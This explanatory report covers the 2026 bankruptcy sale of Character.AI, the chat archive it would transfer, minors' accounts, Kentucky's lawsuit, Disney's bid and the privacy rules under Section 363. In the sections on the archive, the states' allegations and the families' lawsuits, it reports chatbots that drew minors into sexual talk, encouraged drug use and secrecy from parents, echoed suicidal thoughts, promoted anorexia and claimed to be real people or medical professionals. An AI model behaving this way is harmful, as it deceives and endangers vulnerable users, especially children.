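# The challenge by 42 attorneys general to the sale of Character.AI users' chats in bankruptcy (November 2026)

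## Character.AI and how a bankruptcy court sells a company

Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people talk with chatbots that play characters. Its owner, Character Technologies, Inc., filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put the platform up for auction along with its users' stored conversations. In November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the bankruptcy court to reject the sale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company announced a winning bidder on 2 December. As of 6 December, the sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

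### The company

Character.AI users pick or build a character and chat with it by text or voice. The characters include celebrities, historical figures and anime heroes, and users can publish the ones they build for others to talk to. The company said in its marketing that "Characters are good at pretending to be real," a line the Kentucky Attorney General later quoted in a complaint against it.

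Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Two years later, it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in a round led by the venture capital firm a16z, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). Both founders returned to Google in August 2024, in a deal where Google hired them and licensed the technology without buying the company. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls this a "hackquisition" and puts the price at $2.7 billion.

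The remaining firm had about 70 people, and its employees now owned it. It stopped developing its own AI models and ran the app on open-source ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. In August 2025, fourteen months before the bankruptcy, its executives were still talking to investors about a valuation above $1 billion.

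The best account of Character.AI's finances is a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, who became chief executive shortly before the bankruptcy filing. Luis Rijo, who follows the court docket for the trade site PPC Land, summarized it in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). Adams said the app had about 12 million monthly active users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. In August 2026 the company earned $2.8 million from subscriptions and about $2.5 million from advertising, but it was still losing $8–9 million a month, which implies monthly spending of roughly $14 million.

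Computing was the largest part of that. It cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, according to the declaration, as reported by the news site 404 Media and cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In the first eight months of 2026 it cost $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. The company had halved its monthly computing costs in two years, but they still exceeded its total revenue in its best month.

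In its public statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The legal problems were mainly lawsuits and state investigations over harm to minors. The company also had computing bills to pay, and Koebler reads the filings as an admission that the business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits. The monthly figures support this reading.

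But many AI companies lose money and find someone to cover the losses, and here the lawsuits seem to have been decisive. From August 2025 an investment bank approached about 28 possible buyers and investors for the company. It got one proposal, which the company could not use. The company's current banker, Adam Dunayer, told the court the feedback was that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, points out that Dunayer was trying to persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough, so he had a reason to stress how thoroughly the company had already searched. Still, a banker selling a company gains little by telling the court that its legal troubles deter buyers.

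Before the filing, Disney hired the previous chief executive, Karandeep Anand, in September 2026 and took on 66 of the company's 86 staff. *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that the company had $59.4 million in cash. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. At August's rate of loss, the cash would have lasted about seven months, enough to keep the app running through a sale but not much longer.

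### How a Section 363 sale runs

Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. The bankrupt company, which lawyers call the debtor, normally stays under its own management, and the filing halts most lawsuits and debt collection against it. Character Technologies' case is number 26-11603 in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, before Judge Brendan L. Shannon. The company said on the first day that it wanted to sell rather than reorganise, and that it would wind the platform down if no bidder offered to keep it going.

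The sale is called a 363 sale, after section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. A bankrupt shoe shop can keep selling shoes without asking anyone, but to sell the shop itself it needs a judge's approval, after the people affected have been notified and had a chance to be heard. The buyer can usually take the assets "free and clear", which means that old debts and claims stay with the debtor and the people who hold them seek payment from the sale money. Given Character Technologies' legal history, this is a large part of the sale's appeal. A buyer who would not have bought the company in 2025 might well want its app in 2026 without the lawsuits.

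The steps run roughly as follows.

1. The debtor asks the court to approve bidding rules, which fix who may bid, by what date, and by how much a new offer must beat the last. Character Technologies filed its request on 13 October, and the court approved the rules on 4 November.

2. Before the auction the debtor usually signs a contract with a first bidder, the stalking horse, whose offer sets the price that others must beat. Disney took this role with a $20 million offer for a licence to the company's technology. The rules allowed further stalking horses for other assets, and a company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC signed a $10 million contract for the platform on 16 November, as Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports.

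3. A stalking horse pays for lawyers and research, and a rival can then use its work to outbid it. It therefore asks for a break-up fee, a payment it receives if someone else wins. Disney's was $700,000, or 3.5 per cent of its price. Because the fee comes out of the sale money, a rival bid of $20.5 million would have left creditors with $19.8 million, less than Disney's own offer. The rules dealt with this by making any rival for Disney's place bid at least $21.7 million, which is the price plus the fee plus another $1 million. The states thought that floor far too high. In their view, which Rijo sets out in *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (2026), it shut out bids from $15.2 million upwards that would have left the creditors better off.

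4. Anyone with a stake in the case may object in writing. The general deadline was 18 November, six days before bids were due. Under the court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), only a few objections remain open after the auction, such as complaints about how the debtor ran it or about a winner that was not a stalking horse. A party that objects to the very idea of the sale has to speak up early, possibly before it knows who the buyer will be.

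5. If rival bids qualify, the bidders compete at an auction. The debtor picks the winner and normally names a backup bidder in case the winner fails to pay.

6. At the sale hearing the judge decides whether to approve the result. Winning the auction does not make anyone the owner. The judge looks at whether the debtor has a sound business reason to sell, whether it gave proper notice, and whether the buyer dealt in good faith.

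7. If satisfied, the judge signs a sale order, which approves the sale and can attach conditions to it. Any binding limit on what a buyer may do with users' chats would most naturally go here, or into the contract that the order approves.

8. At closing, the money and the assets change hands. Disney's agreement originally set 17 December as the last date for this. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company gave about 31 December as the expected date for both of its sales.

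### Who gets the money

The proceeds go to the bankruptcy estate, the pool of property from which the debtor pays its creditors. Lenders with collateral are paid first, up to the value of that collateral. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers and bankers, come next, followed by certain priority debts such as some unpaid wages and taxes. Ordinary unsecured creditors, such as suppliers with unpaid bills and people with claims from lawsuits, are paid after that. Shareholders get whatever is left, which is often nothing. A lower sale price therefore hurts the people near the back of the queue, who have good reason to object to it.

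The managers of a debtor owe a duty to the estate to get as much as they reasonably can. The rules in this case refer to "higher or otherwise better offers", which allows a debtor to prefer, for example, a slightly lower bid that is more likely to close. Dunayer told the court that when Character Technologies' independent directors compared two early proposals, they also considered the company's "ability to safely operate its platform after a transaction". But directors who turned down several million dollars to protect users' privacy, with no law or court order requiring it, would have to justify that decision to the creditors.

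Users mostly have no part in this process. The company told the court on 13 October that it did not believe its current and past users, about 163 million people, were creditors entitled to notice of the case. It said that contacting them all, even by email, would be "cost-prohibitive", so it would use blog posts and links on its platform instead. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company used much smaller user numbers elsewhere in the same filings. The 163 million figure covers everyone who ever used the service, while the 12 million figure covers only those active in a month. Users without a claim get no share of the sale proceeds. Conditions that protect their chats, such as a ban on using them for advertising, make the platform worth less to a buyer and so reduce what creditors receive.

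Time pressure has the same effect. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) argues for pausing the sale of the data and the models, but grants that a court would understandably want to sell them before they lose value. At August's rate of loss, a month's delay would have cost nearly as much as the $10 million opening offer for the platform, though the staff cuts have presumably lowered that rate since.

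### Why state attorneys general appear in the case

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, elected by voters in most states. The duties include enforcing consumer-protection law, which typically forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. An attorney general can sue a company in the state's name without being a customer or having lost money, and so can speak for users who have no lawyer and may not know the case exists.

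Bankruptcy is federal law, but a debtor must still follow these state laws in running its business. Governments can sue to enforce their regulatory powers despite the halt on lawsuits, although they generally cannot collect money judgments while the case is open. The federal bankruptcy rules also let an attorney general speak on behalf of consumer creditors if the judge finds that this serves the public interest. If the court accepted the company's position that its users are not creditors, attorneys general would have a weaker basis for speaking on their behalf, but the company would still have to follow state law and states could still enforce it.

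Some states also have claims against the company. Kentucky sued it in January 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first case by a state over harm from a chatbot. Kentucky and Pennsylvania are both on the company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors. A higher sale price could help them as creditors, but the conditions they want as regulators could lower it.

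On 14 October the coalition made its first filing, a notice of interest, to tell the court and the other parties that the states had a stake in the case and reserved their right to object later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states had begun investigating the company after a wrongful-death lawsuit in 2024 and had been negotiating safety and privacy terms with it, but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy. If the court approved a sale without conditions, the states might have to start again with a new owner. At the coalition's urging, the court also ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises it on how a sale would affect customers' privacy (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

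### Timeline

The number of attorneys general changed during the case. The October counts of objectors below come from *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026).

- 12 October 2026: Character Technologies files for Chapter 11 in Delaware.
- 13 October: The company asks the court to approve bidding rules, with Disney as stalking horse.
- 14 October: The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia file their notice of interest.
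- 23 October: The attorneys general of 31 states and the District of Columbia object to the bidding rules.
- 28 October: Eight more states join the objection; Florida also joins before the hearing.
- 30 October: Judge Shannon indicates at a hearing that he will overrule the objections.
- 4 November: The court approves the bidding rules.
- 11 November: The states object to the Disney licence.
- 16 November: Smirks and Pangs signs its contract for the platform.
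- 18 November: The general deadline for objections to the sale passes.
- 20 November: The states make a further filing, which Jones cites in arguing for a pause.
- 24 November: Bidding closes at noon, Eastern time.
- 24 November: California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces that 42 attorneys general oppose the sale of the platform and its chats.
- 1 December: Scheduled date of the auction, which the company had first planned for 23 November.
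- 2 December: The company announces the winning bidders.
- 7 and 8 December: Dates for the sale hearing, originally due on 24 November and then on 3 and 4 December.

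## What the stored chats contain and how minors' conversations came to be among them

People talk to the same Character.AI character for weeks or months, and the company keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The app needs this record because a character's next reply depends partly on what the user has already told it. By October 2026 the company had four years of chats.

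### The records

The website opened to the public in September 2022. *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (刘, 2026) reports that by March 2023 users had sent its characters more than 2 billion messages, half of them in the previous month. By August 2025 users were spending more than 2 billion minutes a month in chats, according to a press figure cited in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). The archive must now be many times larger than it was in 2023.

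In their October notice to the court, which Bot Mutiny summarises, the states listed the stored data as the content of conversations and audio calls, account details, behavioural data, device identifiers, and payment information for subscribers. Character.AI added voice calls in June 2024.

Each chat is linked to the user's profile and to an IP address, which identifies an internet connection and often reveals the user's town, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Other location data may also be attached. The chats are also linked to risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged. The release does not explain what the scores measure. If they reflect talk of suicide, for example, they would identify the most vulnerable users without anyone having to read a chat.

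Removing names would do little to hide who wrote a long chat. The states argue that a chat history can contain enough about a person's job, home life and whereabouts to identify them, which makes "traditional methods of deidentification impossible in such cases". This seems right for someone who has confided in a character for months, but it is less true of someone who chatted with an anime character for ten minutes. A large share of the accounts may hold little more than a short chat like that.

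### Why people tell a character so much

In chats with a companion bot, users often write down the reasons for what they do, and the bot asks follow-up questions. A shop's customer file contains a name, an address, a payment history and a list of purchases. It might show that a customer bought a pregnancy test or a book on divorce, without showing why.

Character.AI's design encourages users to confide in its characters, which answer at any hour and stay in role. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for children, tested the app in 2025 and judged that its chatbots were "designed to create emotional bonds with users". It also found that characters could claim to be real people, contradicting the disclaimer on the screen. Kentucky cites this assessment in its complaint, along with two surveys about AI in general. In one, 12 per cent of teenagers said they used AI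 companions for emotional or mental health support. In the other, 38 per cent of students agreed that it was easier to talk to AI than to their parents. Both surveys suggest that many teenagers confide in chatbots, though neither measured how often this happened on Character.AI.

Users have more reason to share private things with characters called "therapist" or "physician", because people expect a therapist to ask about things they tell nobody else. The Illinois Attorney General calls these characters "seemingly confidential advisors". A licensed therapist has a legal duty to keep a patient's secrets, but a company does not take on that duty by letting a user name a chatbot "therapist".

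Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine brought a case over such characters in May 2026. It concerns a chatbot named Emilie, which allegedly presented itself as a medical professional and had more than 45,000 interactions with users by mid-April, according to the law firm Dechert. The state wants a court order barring chatbots on the platform from acting as medical professionals. Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional, that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, and that users told this cannot reasonably claim to have relied on what a character said.

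That does not help much with the archive, though it may be a good answer to a complaint about bad medical advice. A person can know that Emilie is made up and still tell her the truth about their drinking.

In a role-play, the user is often playing a character too, so a stranger reading the log may not be able to tell whether a message about wanting to die is a confession or a line of dialogue. Any count of "chats about suicide" would therefore include some fictional ones. A buyer, or a buyer's software, could also treat a teenager's invented story as fact about the teenager.

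### What the attorneys general allege

The states say the archive includes chats in which characters drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations, and chats in which users disclosed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said "People poured their most private moments into this app," and mentioned children who talked about suicide and children who "were pulled into sexual conversations" (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*). *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026) adds that chatbots encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents.

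These are allegations, and outsiders can check only some of them. Kentucky obtained internal documents from the company under a confidentiality agreement and used them in its lawsuit. In the public version of the complaint, most of the chat excerpts are redacted, as is the number of chat threads that investigators found on one subject. At least one state has therefore probably seen a good deal of evidence, but people without access to it can't tell what share of the archive is like this.

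The public examples come mostly from journalists and from families who sued. In 2024, a reporter posing as a 16-year-old found a chatbot that promoted anorexia and encouraged extreme dieting. The app showed a warning only after the harmful exchange. In December 2025, *60 Minutes* reported on a 13-year-old girl who had told the app's chatbots 55 times that she intended to kill herself. According to the programme, the app never alerted her parents or sought other help for her.

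The company has rejected the general charge that it neglected safety. It told *60 Minutes* that it had "always prioritized safety for all users", and in *An Update on Character.ai* it called a safe experience "a top priority" during the bankruptcy. It has also made several safety changes. In October 2024 it added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line when they type certain phrases, and a notice after an hour of continuous use. That December it limited minors to characters its safety staff had reviewed. In March 2025 it began sending parents a weekly summary of how long their child spent on the app and with which characters. Giella reports that in 2026 it announced more help for users who express suicidal thoughts and closer monitoring of conversations.

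Kentucky considers all this inadequate. The parents' summary left out what the chats were about, and a child could avoid it by changing the email address on the account. The company's changes suggest that it took the problem seriously from late 2024, but by then the archive had been filling up for two years, and the changes did not address the chats already in it.

### How minors' chats built up

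Until late 2025, Character.AI asked users for their date of birth but did not check the answer. Some of its characters would obviously appeal to children. Kentucky names chatbots based on *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*.

The families' lawsuits brought this to public attention. Megan Garcia filed the first in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had grown attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the chatbot held sexual conversations with him and echoed his suicidal thoughts. His parents had restricted his internet use when he was younger and warned him about strangers online, but they had never heard of this kind of AI.

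Two Texas families sued that December. One of the mothers, A.F., later told a Senate subcommittee that she was the second person in the United States to bring a product liability case against an AI company (*Testimony of A.F.*, 2025). Her suit alleges that the app endangered the physical and mental health of her son, who has autism.

Three more families sued in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. One of the Colorado cases concerns Juliana Peralta, the 13-year-old in the *60 Minutes* report, who died in November 2023. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that announced the cases, alleged that the company "knowingly designed chatbots to mimic human relationships". Character.AI and Google, which some of the families had also sued, have since settled, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The allegations remain unproven because a settlement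 involves no finding on who was right.

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats (free conversation with a character) by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit in steps. It said it would estimate users' ages with its own software and outside services, and use face scans and identity documents where these were not enough. Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, called the move "a very bold step". The company described its measures as more conservative than its peers' in many respects.

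Critics doubted that the ban would work. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who has represented families suing the company, said the company had not explained how it would check ages or protect privacy while doing so (Fortune, 2025). In the weeks after the announcement, researchers working with *60 Minutes* got in by giving a false age. Minors could still use Stories, in which the user sets up a scene between characters and watches it unfold. The states add that the company adopted the ban voluntarily and that a buyer could reverse it.

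The ban slowed the growth of the archive but did not remove existing chats. Under-18s could no longer start or continue a chat, but they could still read their old ones, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, so the company must have kept them. This was arguably kind to teenagers who had suddenly lost access to a companion, but it also meant that three years of minors' chats were still on the servers when the company went bankrupt eleven months later.

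### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed the state's suit on 8 January 2026, against the two founders as well as the company. Much of the complaint is about dangerous conversations, but three of its five counts deal with data:

- **Unfair collection of children's data.** Kentucky says the company built chatbots that would attract children and win their trust, and so led them to reveal their names, ages, feelings and health problems. It then allegedly used these chats to improve its AI model and earn subscription revenue.
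- **Breach of the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act.** This law took effect on 1 January 2026, a week before the suit. It treats personal data from "known" children under 13 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent. Kentucky asks the court to declare that the company would break the law if it carried on as before.
- **Breach of other state privacy protections.** Here Kentucky relies on two statutes and the state constitution, and alleges that the company stored children's chat logs without parental consent or adequate security.

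The word "known" could be a problem for the second claim, because a company that accepts whatever birth date a user types can argue that it did not know a nine-year-old was nine. Kentucky would probably reply that the company chose not to find out. The first claim avoids the problem by treating the lack of age checks as unfair in itself.

If Kentucky won on these counts, part of the archive would be data that the company should never have collected in that way. But the complaint does not specifically ask for that data to be deleted. Kentucky seeks penalties of $2,000 for each wilful violation, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to stop it, including orders to prevent "further misuse" of minors' data.

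Lawyers expected other states to follow. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described legal theories those states could adopt. But by mid-October, Kentucky's attorney general was still the only one to have sued.

The case appears to be open. The states attached the complaint to their October notice, and no ruling or settlement had come to light by 6 December. The attached copy has a court clerk's stamp of 7 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*), though this may just be the date someone requested it. The bankruptcy does not halt a state's enforcement suit, and the founders are not the bankrupt party, so the claims against them can normally proceed too.

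### How many accounts, and how many minors

Several numbers appear in reports on the case, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Date | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6 million | US accounts ever created | 13 March 2025 | Company records, cited by Kentucky |
| 2.1 million | US accounts with a declared age under 18 | 13 March 2025 | Company records, cited by Kentucky |
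| 20 million | Users active in a month | 2025 | The company, under Anand |
| 12 million | Users active in a month | October 2026 | Sworn declaration by Colin Adams |
| 163 million | Everyone who has ever used the service | October 2026 | The company's request to limit notice of the case |

The first two figures matter most for the sale, because an account can hold chats even if its owner left years ago. The states gave them in their October notice, and the November press releases rounded the larger one to "more than 21 million". Both figures count accounts, and one person may have several. They stop 19 months before the bankruptcy, so the number of US accounts has almost certainly grown since. The states concentrate on Americans, but the 163 million figure suggests that most people who have used the service live outside the United States.

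The 20 million figure is out of date. Anand gave it while he was running the company, and Kentucky took it from a statistics website in late 2025. The states repeated it in October 2026, two days after Adams put the number at 12 million. Kentucky also says that over 180 million people visit the website each month. That is more than the company says have ever used the service, so the figure probably counts visits.

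If both monthly figures are right, the app lost about 8 million users in a year, but this is weak evidence of how many children used it. The chat ban alone can hardly explain the drop, since fewer than 10 per cent of users, or at most 2 million people, said they were under 18. Some of the others who left may have been minors who had claimed to be adults until the new age checks identified them. But adults may also have left because of the checks or the growing number of advertisements, and the company may have changed how it counts users.

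There are better reasons to think that 2.1 million is too low. A child who wanted an adult's account only had to type a different year of birth. Children had more reason to do this after December 2024, when the company limited the characters available to minors, and more still after the ban. The states consider it likely that "significant under-18 user data was misclassified as adult data". In October 2025 the company announced that it would start identifying minors, which implies that it could not do so reliably before.

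Nobody has published a good estimate of the gap between the official and true numbers of minors' accounts, but even a fairly low rate of lying about age would make it large. About 19.5 million of the US accounts had a declared age of 18 or over, or no declared age. If minors had opened one in ten of them, the true number of minors' accounts would be about 4 million, nearly double the official figure.

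The age checks introduced in late 2025 may have corrected some of these labels, though they presumably worked best on people still using the app. For an account abandoned in 2023, the company may have little evidence of the owner's age besides the birth date they typed and the chats themselves.

Some users who were minors when they wrote their chats are also adults now. Someone who truthfully signed up as a 16-year-old in 2022 was 20 by the time of the bankruptcy, so a search for current minors would miss everything they wrote at 16. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) quotes the states' November objection, which sought to protect chats "created when they were minors", whatever the user's age now. The effect of any promise to leave minors' accounts out of a sale depends on which definition of a minor's account the company uses and how far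 it trusts the birth dates.

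## Disney's bid, the states' first filings and the privacy ombudsman (October and November 2026)

When Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, it already had a buyer for some of its assets. Disney Worldwide Services offered $20 million for a licence to Character's technology but did not want the app. That left the platform and its stored chats for another buyer, and the sale proceeded in two parts. Disney was the only named bidder for the first month, so much of what the states wrote in October concerns an offer that did not include the chats.

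### What Disney offered to buy

Disney offered $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company owned. The deal excluded the app, the brand and the users' data. The company told the court on 27 October that Disney was not buying any personally identifiable information, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Because the licence was non-exclusive, the company could still sell or license the same technology to others, including a buyer of the app.

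Disney was an unlikely bidder. It had earlier wanted its own characters off the app, according to Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026).

Much of the deal took place before the bankruptcy. According to Rijo's account of the states' court papers, the two companies signed a non-disclosure agreement on 19 August 2026 and a set of contracts on 18 September. The contracts let Disney recruit the company's staff, including up to six "Key Employees", and Disney paid $5.5 million in advance. It budgeted $180 million for the staff, nine times the price of the licence. Before filing for bankruptcy, the company also signed releases, giving up legal claims against Disney and its own former chief executive.

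Creditors could reasonably resent this, because most of Disney's budget was for people and presumably very little of that part would reach the estate. But Disney could have tried to hire the employees without paying the company anything, and the licence at least brought in some money.

The releases could matter more than the licence. A bankruptcy estate can sometimes sue to recover property that the company transferred for too little before filing. If the September contracts were a bad bargain, the estate might have a valuable claim against Disney. No court had considered whether it had one, and the releases, if they stood, would probably prevent any court from doing so.

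### The notice of 14 October

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a Notice of Interest and Reservation of Rights. The notice was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection, as Bot Mutiny points out. The states wrote that the company had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale would have to address. They set nine conditions for a buyer and reserved the right to ask for a privacy ombudsman.

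Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said the states wanted to stop anyone using the bankruptcy "to sell off this highly personal information to the highest bidder" (Nguyen, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, 2026). The company had not yet said whether users' conversations were for sale.

The notice helped the states even though it contained no request to the judge. Any bidder who read the court file now knew that 40 attorneys general cared about the chats, and could not easily claim later to be surprised by their demands. A bidder could also lower its offer to allow for those demands, so the notice may have cost the creditors money.

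Most of the states acted through one lawyer, Abigail Rushing Ryan, bankruptcy counsel at the National Association of Attorneys General. Eleven states did not take part, including Texas, Arizona and Florida, though Florida later joined the notice on its own.

### The dispute over the bidding rules

On 23 October, 31 of the states and the District of Columbia filed a 27-page objection to the company's proposed auction rules. They wanted the court to cut Disney's $700,000 break-up fee and give rival bidders more time and better access. They also asked the judge not to approve the releases through a bidding order, but they did not ask him to undo the September contracts.

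They objected mainly to the $21.7 million minimum for any bidder seeking to replace Disney. The minimum seems modest on headline prices alone, since it is just $1 million more than Disney's price and fee combined.

But the headline prices leave out the $5.5 million that Disney had already paid, which the company would keep whoever won. If Disney won, that payment would count towards its price, so it would owe only another $14.5 million. If a rival won, the estate would receive the rival's whole bid and pay Disney the fee. A rival therefore needed to bid only $15.2 million ($14.5 million plus the fee) to leave the estate as well off as Disney's bid would.

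The table works this through, in millions of dollars.

| Outcome | New money from the winner | Disney's advance payment | Break-up fee | Total for the estate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney wins at $20 million | 14.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Rival wins at $15.2 million | 15.2 | 5.5 | −0.7 | 20.0 |
| Rival wins at $18 million | 18.0 | 5.5 | −0.7 | 22.8 |
| Rival wins at $21.7 million | 21.7 | 5.5 | −0.7 | 26.5 |

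The rules therefore required a rival to improve on Disney's offer by $6.5 million, although the required improvement appeared to be $1 million. If that $1 million had been added to the true break-even point, the minimum would have been $16.2 million.

The states' arithmetic is right if the company could keep the advance payment. A minimum somewhat above break-even serves a purpose, because changing buyers adds legal fees and the new buyer might fail to pay. But the fees and that risk seem unlikely to add up to $6.5 million on a $20 million sale.

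The minimum may not have kept any real bidder away. The long search for buyers before the bankruptcy had drawn only one proposal, which was unusable. A rival to Disney would also have been bidding for technology whose developers had mostly gone to work for Disney, and there may have been nobody willing to pay $16 million for that.

The fee raises a similar problem. It is about 4.8 per cent of the $14.5 million that Disney still had to pay, though it looks ordinary at 3.5 per cent of $20 million. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware held in 1999 that such a fee must be necessary to preserve the value of the estate.

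Eight more states, including Illinois and Virginia, joined the objection on 28 October. They pointed out that Disney would keep the staff, the fee and the releases even if someone outbid it, and they called its offer "nothing more than a veiled attempt to buy releases". With these eight, every signatory of the 14 October notice now formally opposed the rules, according to *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (Rijo, 2026).

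The phrase about buying releases overstates the evidence. Disney makes films and games about characters, and it had just hired most of the staff of a company that built talking characters, so it plausibly wanted the technology too. But Disney had less need to pay for a licence to the developers' old work once it had hired them, and the states had good reason to ask what else the money was for.

### The hearing and the order

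Judge Shannon heard the dispute on 30 October. He indicated he would overrule the objections and approve the rules once the company made certain revisions. The company had argued that it was short of cash and could not support a much longer process.

The company's revised rules, filed on 3 November, kept the $700,000 fee and the $21.7 million minimum. Rijo compared the drafts and found that the objectors had won some changes. The auction moved eight days later, from 23 November to 1 December, and the sale hearing moved from 24 November to 3 and 4 December. Potential rivals gained only four more days to bid, because the bid deadline moved to 24 November.

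The company also removed a paragraph under which a creditor who failed to object would have "consented" to the sale. Bankruptcy law lets a debtor sell property free of another person's interest if that person consents. Treating silence as consent is hard on people who never heard about the sale. The company planned to reach its users through blog posts and links, so many people with possible objections could easily have missed the deadline.

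Disney and most of the objectors accepted the wording of the revised order, although Florida's lawyer still opposed it. The court entered the order on 4 November, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The company's draft overruled the remaining objections to the bidding process "on the merits with prejudice", meaning the objectors could not raise them again, though they could still object to a sale itself.

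### Toysmart and the law of 2005

The states had more success when they asked for an independent expert to look at users' privacy. Bankruptcy law has provided for such experts since 2005 because of a case involving a failed toy shop.

Toysmart.com sold educational toys online, and Disney owned most of it. Toysmart promised in its privacy policy never to share customers' information with a third party. In 2000 it went out of business and put its customer database up for sale. The database held names, addresses, shopping preferences, and family profiles with children's names and birthdays.

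The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, sued Toysmart in July 2000 on the ground that selling the data would make the promise deceptive. It soon agreed to a compromise settlement that let Toysmart sell the list only together with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that would follow the old privacy policy. Dozens of state attorneys general objected that such a sale would still break the promise, and the bankruptcy judge declined to approve the settlement before there was a buyer. In January 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 so that Toysmart would destroy the list.

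Toysmart's customers kept their privacy because the company had a rich owner with a reputation to protect, which the next failed shop might not have. Senator Patrick Leahy cited the case in arguing for a change in the law. He warned that bankrupt firms could sell their customer databases "without any privacy considerations" and hoped that an ombudsman would "prevent future cases like Toysmart.com". Congress adopted the idea in the Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act of 2005.

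Congress based the new rules on companies' own promises because privacy law largely worked that way at the time. Miller explains in an article for the American Bankruptcy Institute that the FTC, then the main enforcer, had few clear rules about what counted as a privacy violation, so it held companies to what they had told people when they collected the data.

### Sections 363(b)(1) and 332

Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code, which allows 363 sales, also contains a rule for personal data. A court applies the rule in this order.

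1. The rule covers only "personally identifiable information". This means details such as a name, home address, email address, phone number or credit card number that a person gave in order to get a product or service. It also includes other information about an identified person, if disclosing it would let someone contact or identify them.

2. The company must have told people about a policy that prohibits passing this information to outsiders, and the policy must have been in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing. If there was no such policy, the debtor can sell the data under the ordinary rules for a 363 sale.

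3. If there was one, the debtor may still sell the data in a way that is consistent with the policy. A policy might forbid selling customer lists, for example, but let the data go along with the whole business.

4. If the sale is not consistent with the policy, it can go ahead only after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, notice to the people affected, and a hearing. The judge must consider the facts and conditions of the sale and find that "no showing was made" that it would violate other law.

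The last test is easier to pass than it may sound, because the judge only has to find that nobody has shown the sale to be unlawful, not that it is lawful. Somebody therefore has to argue in court that the sale would break the law. State attorneys general are well placed to do this because much of the relevant privacy law is state law, which they enforce.

The definition in the first step fits a shop's customer list better than a chat archive. It plainly covers a user's email address, and probably a long conversation linked to that address if the conversation would help someone identify the user. But Congress was thinking about whether a stranger could find or contact a person, and paid little attention to how private the information was. A buyer might argue that a chat about an eating disorder, with the account details removed, falls outside the definition. Whether it does would depend partly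 on how easily someone could identify the writer from the text.

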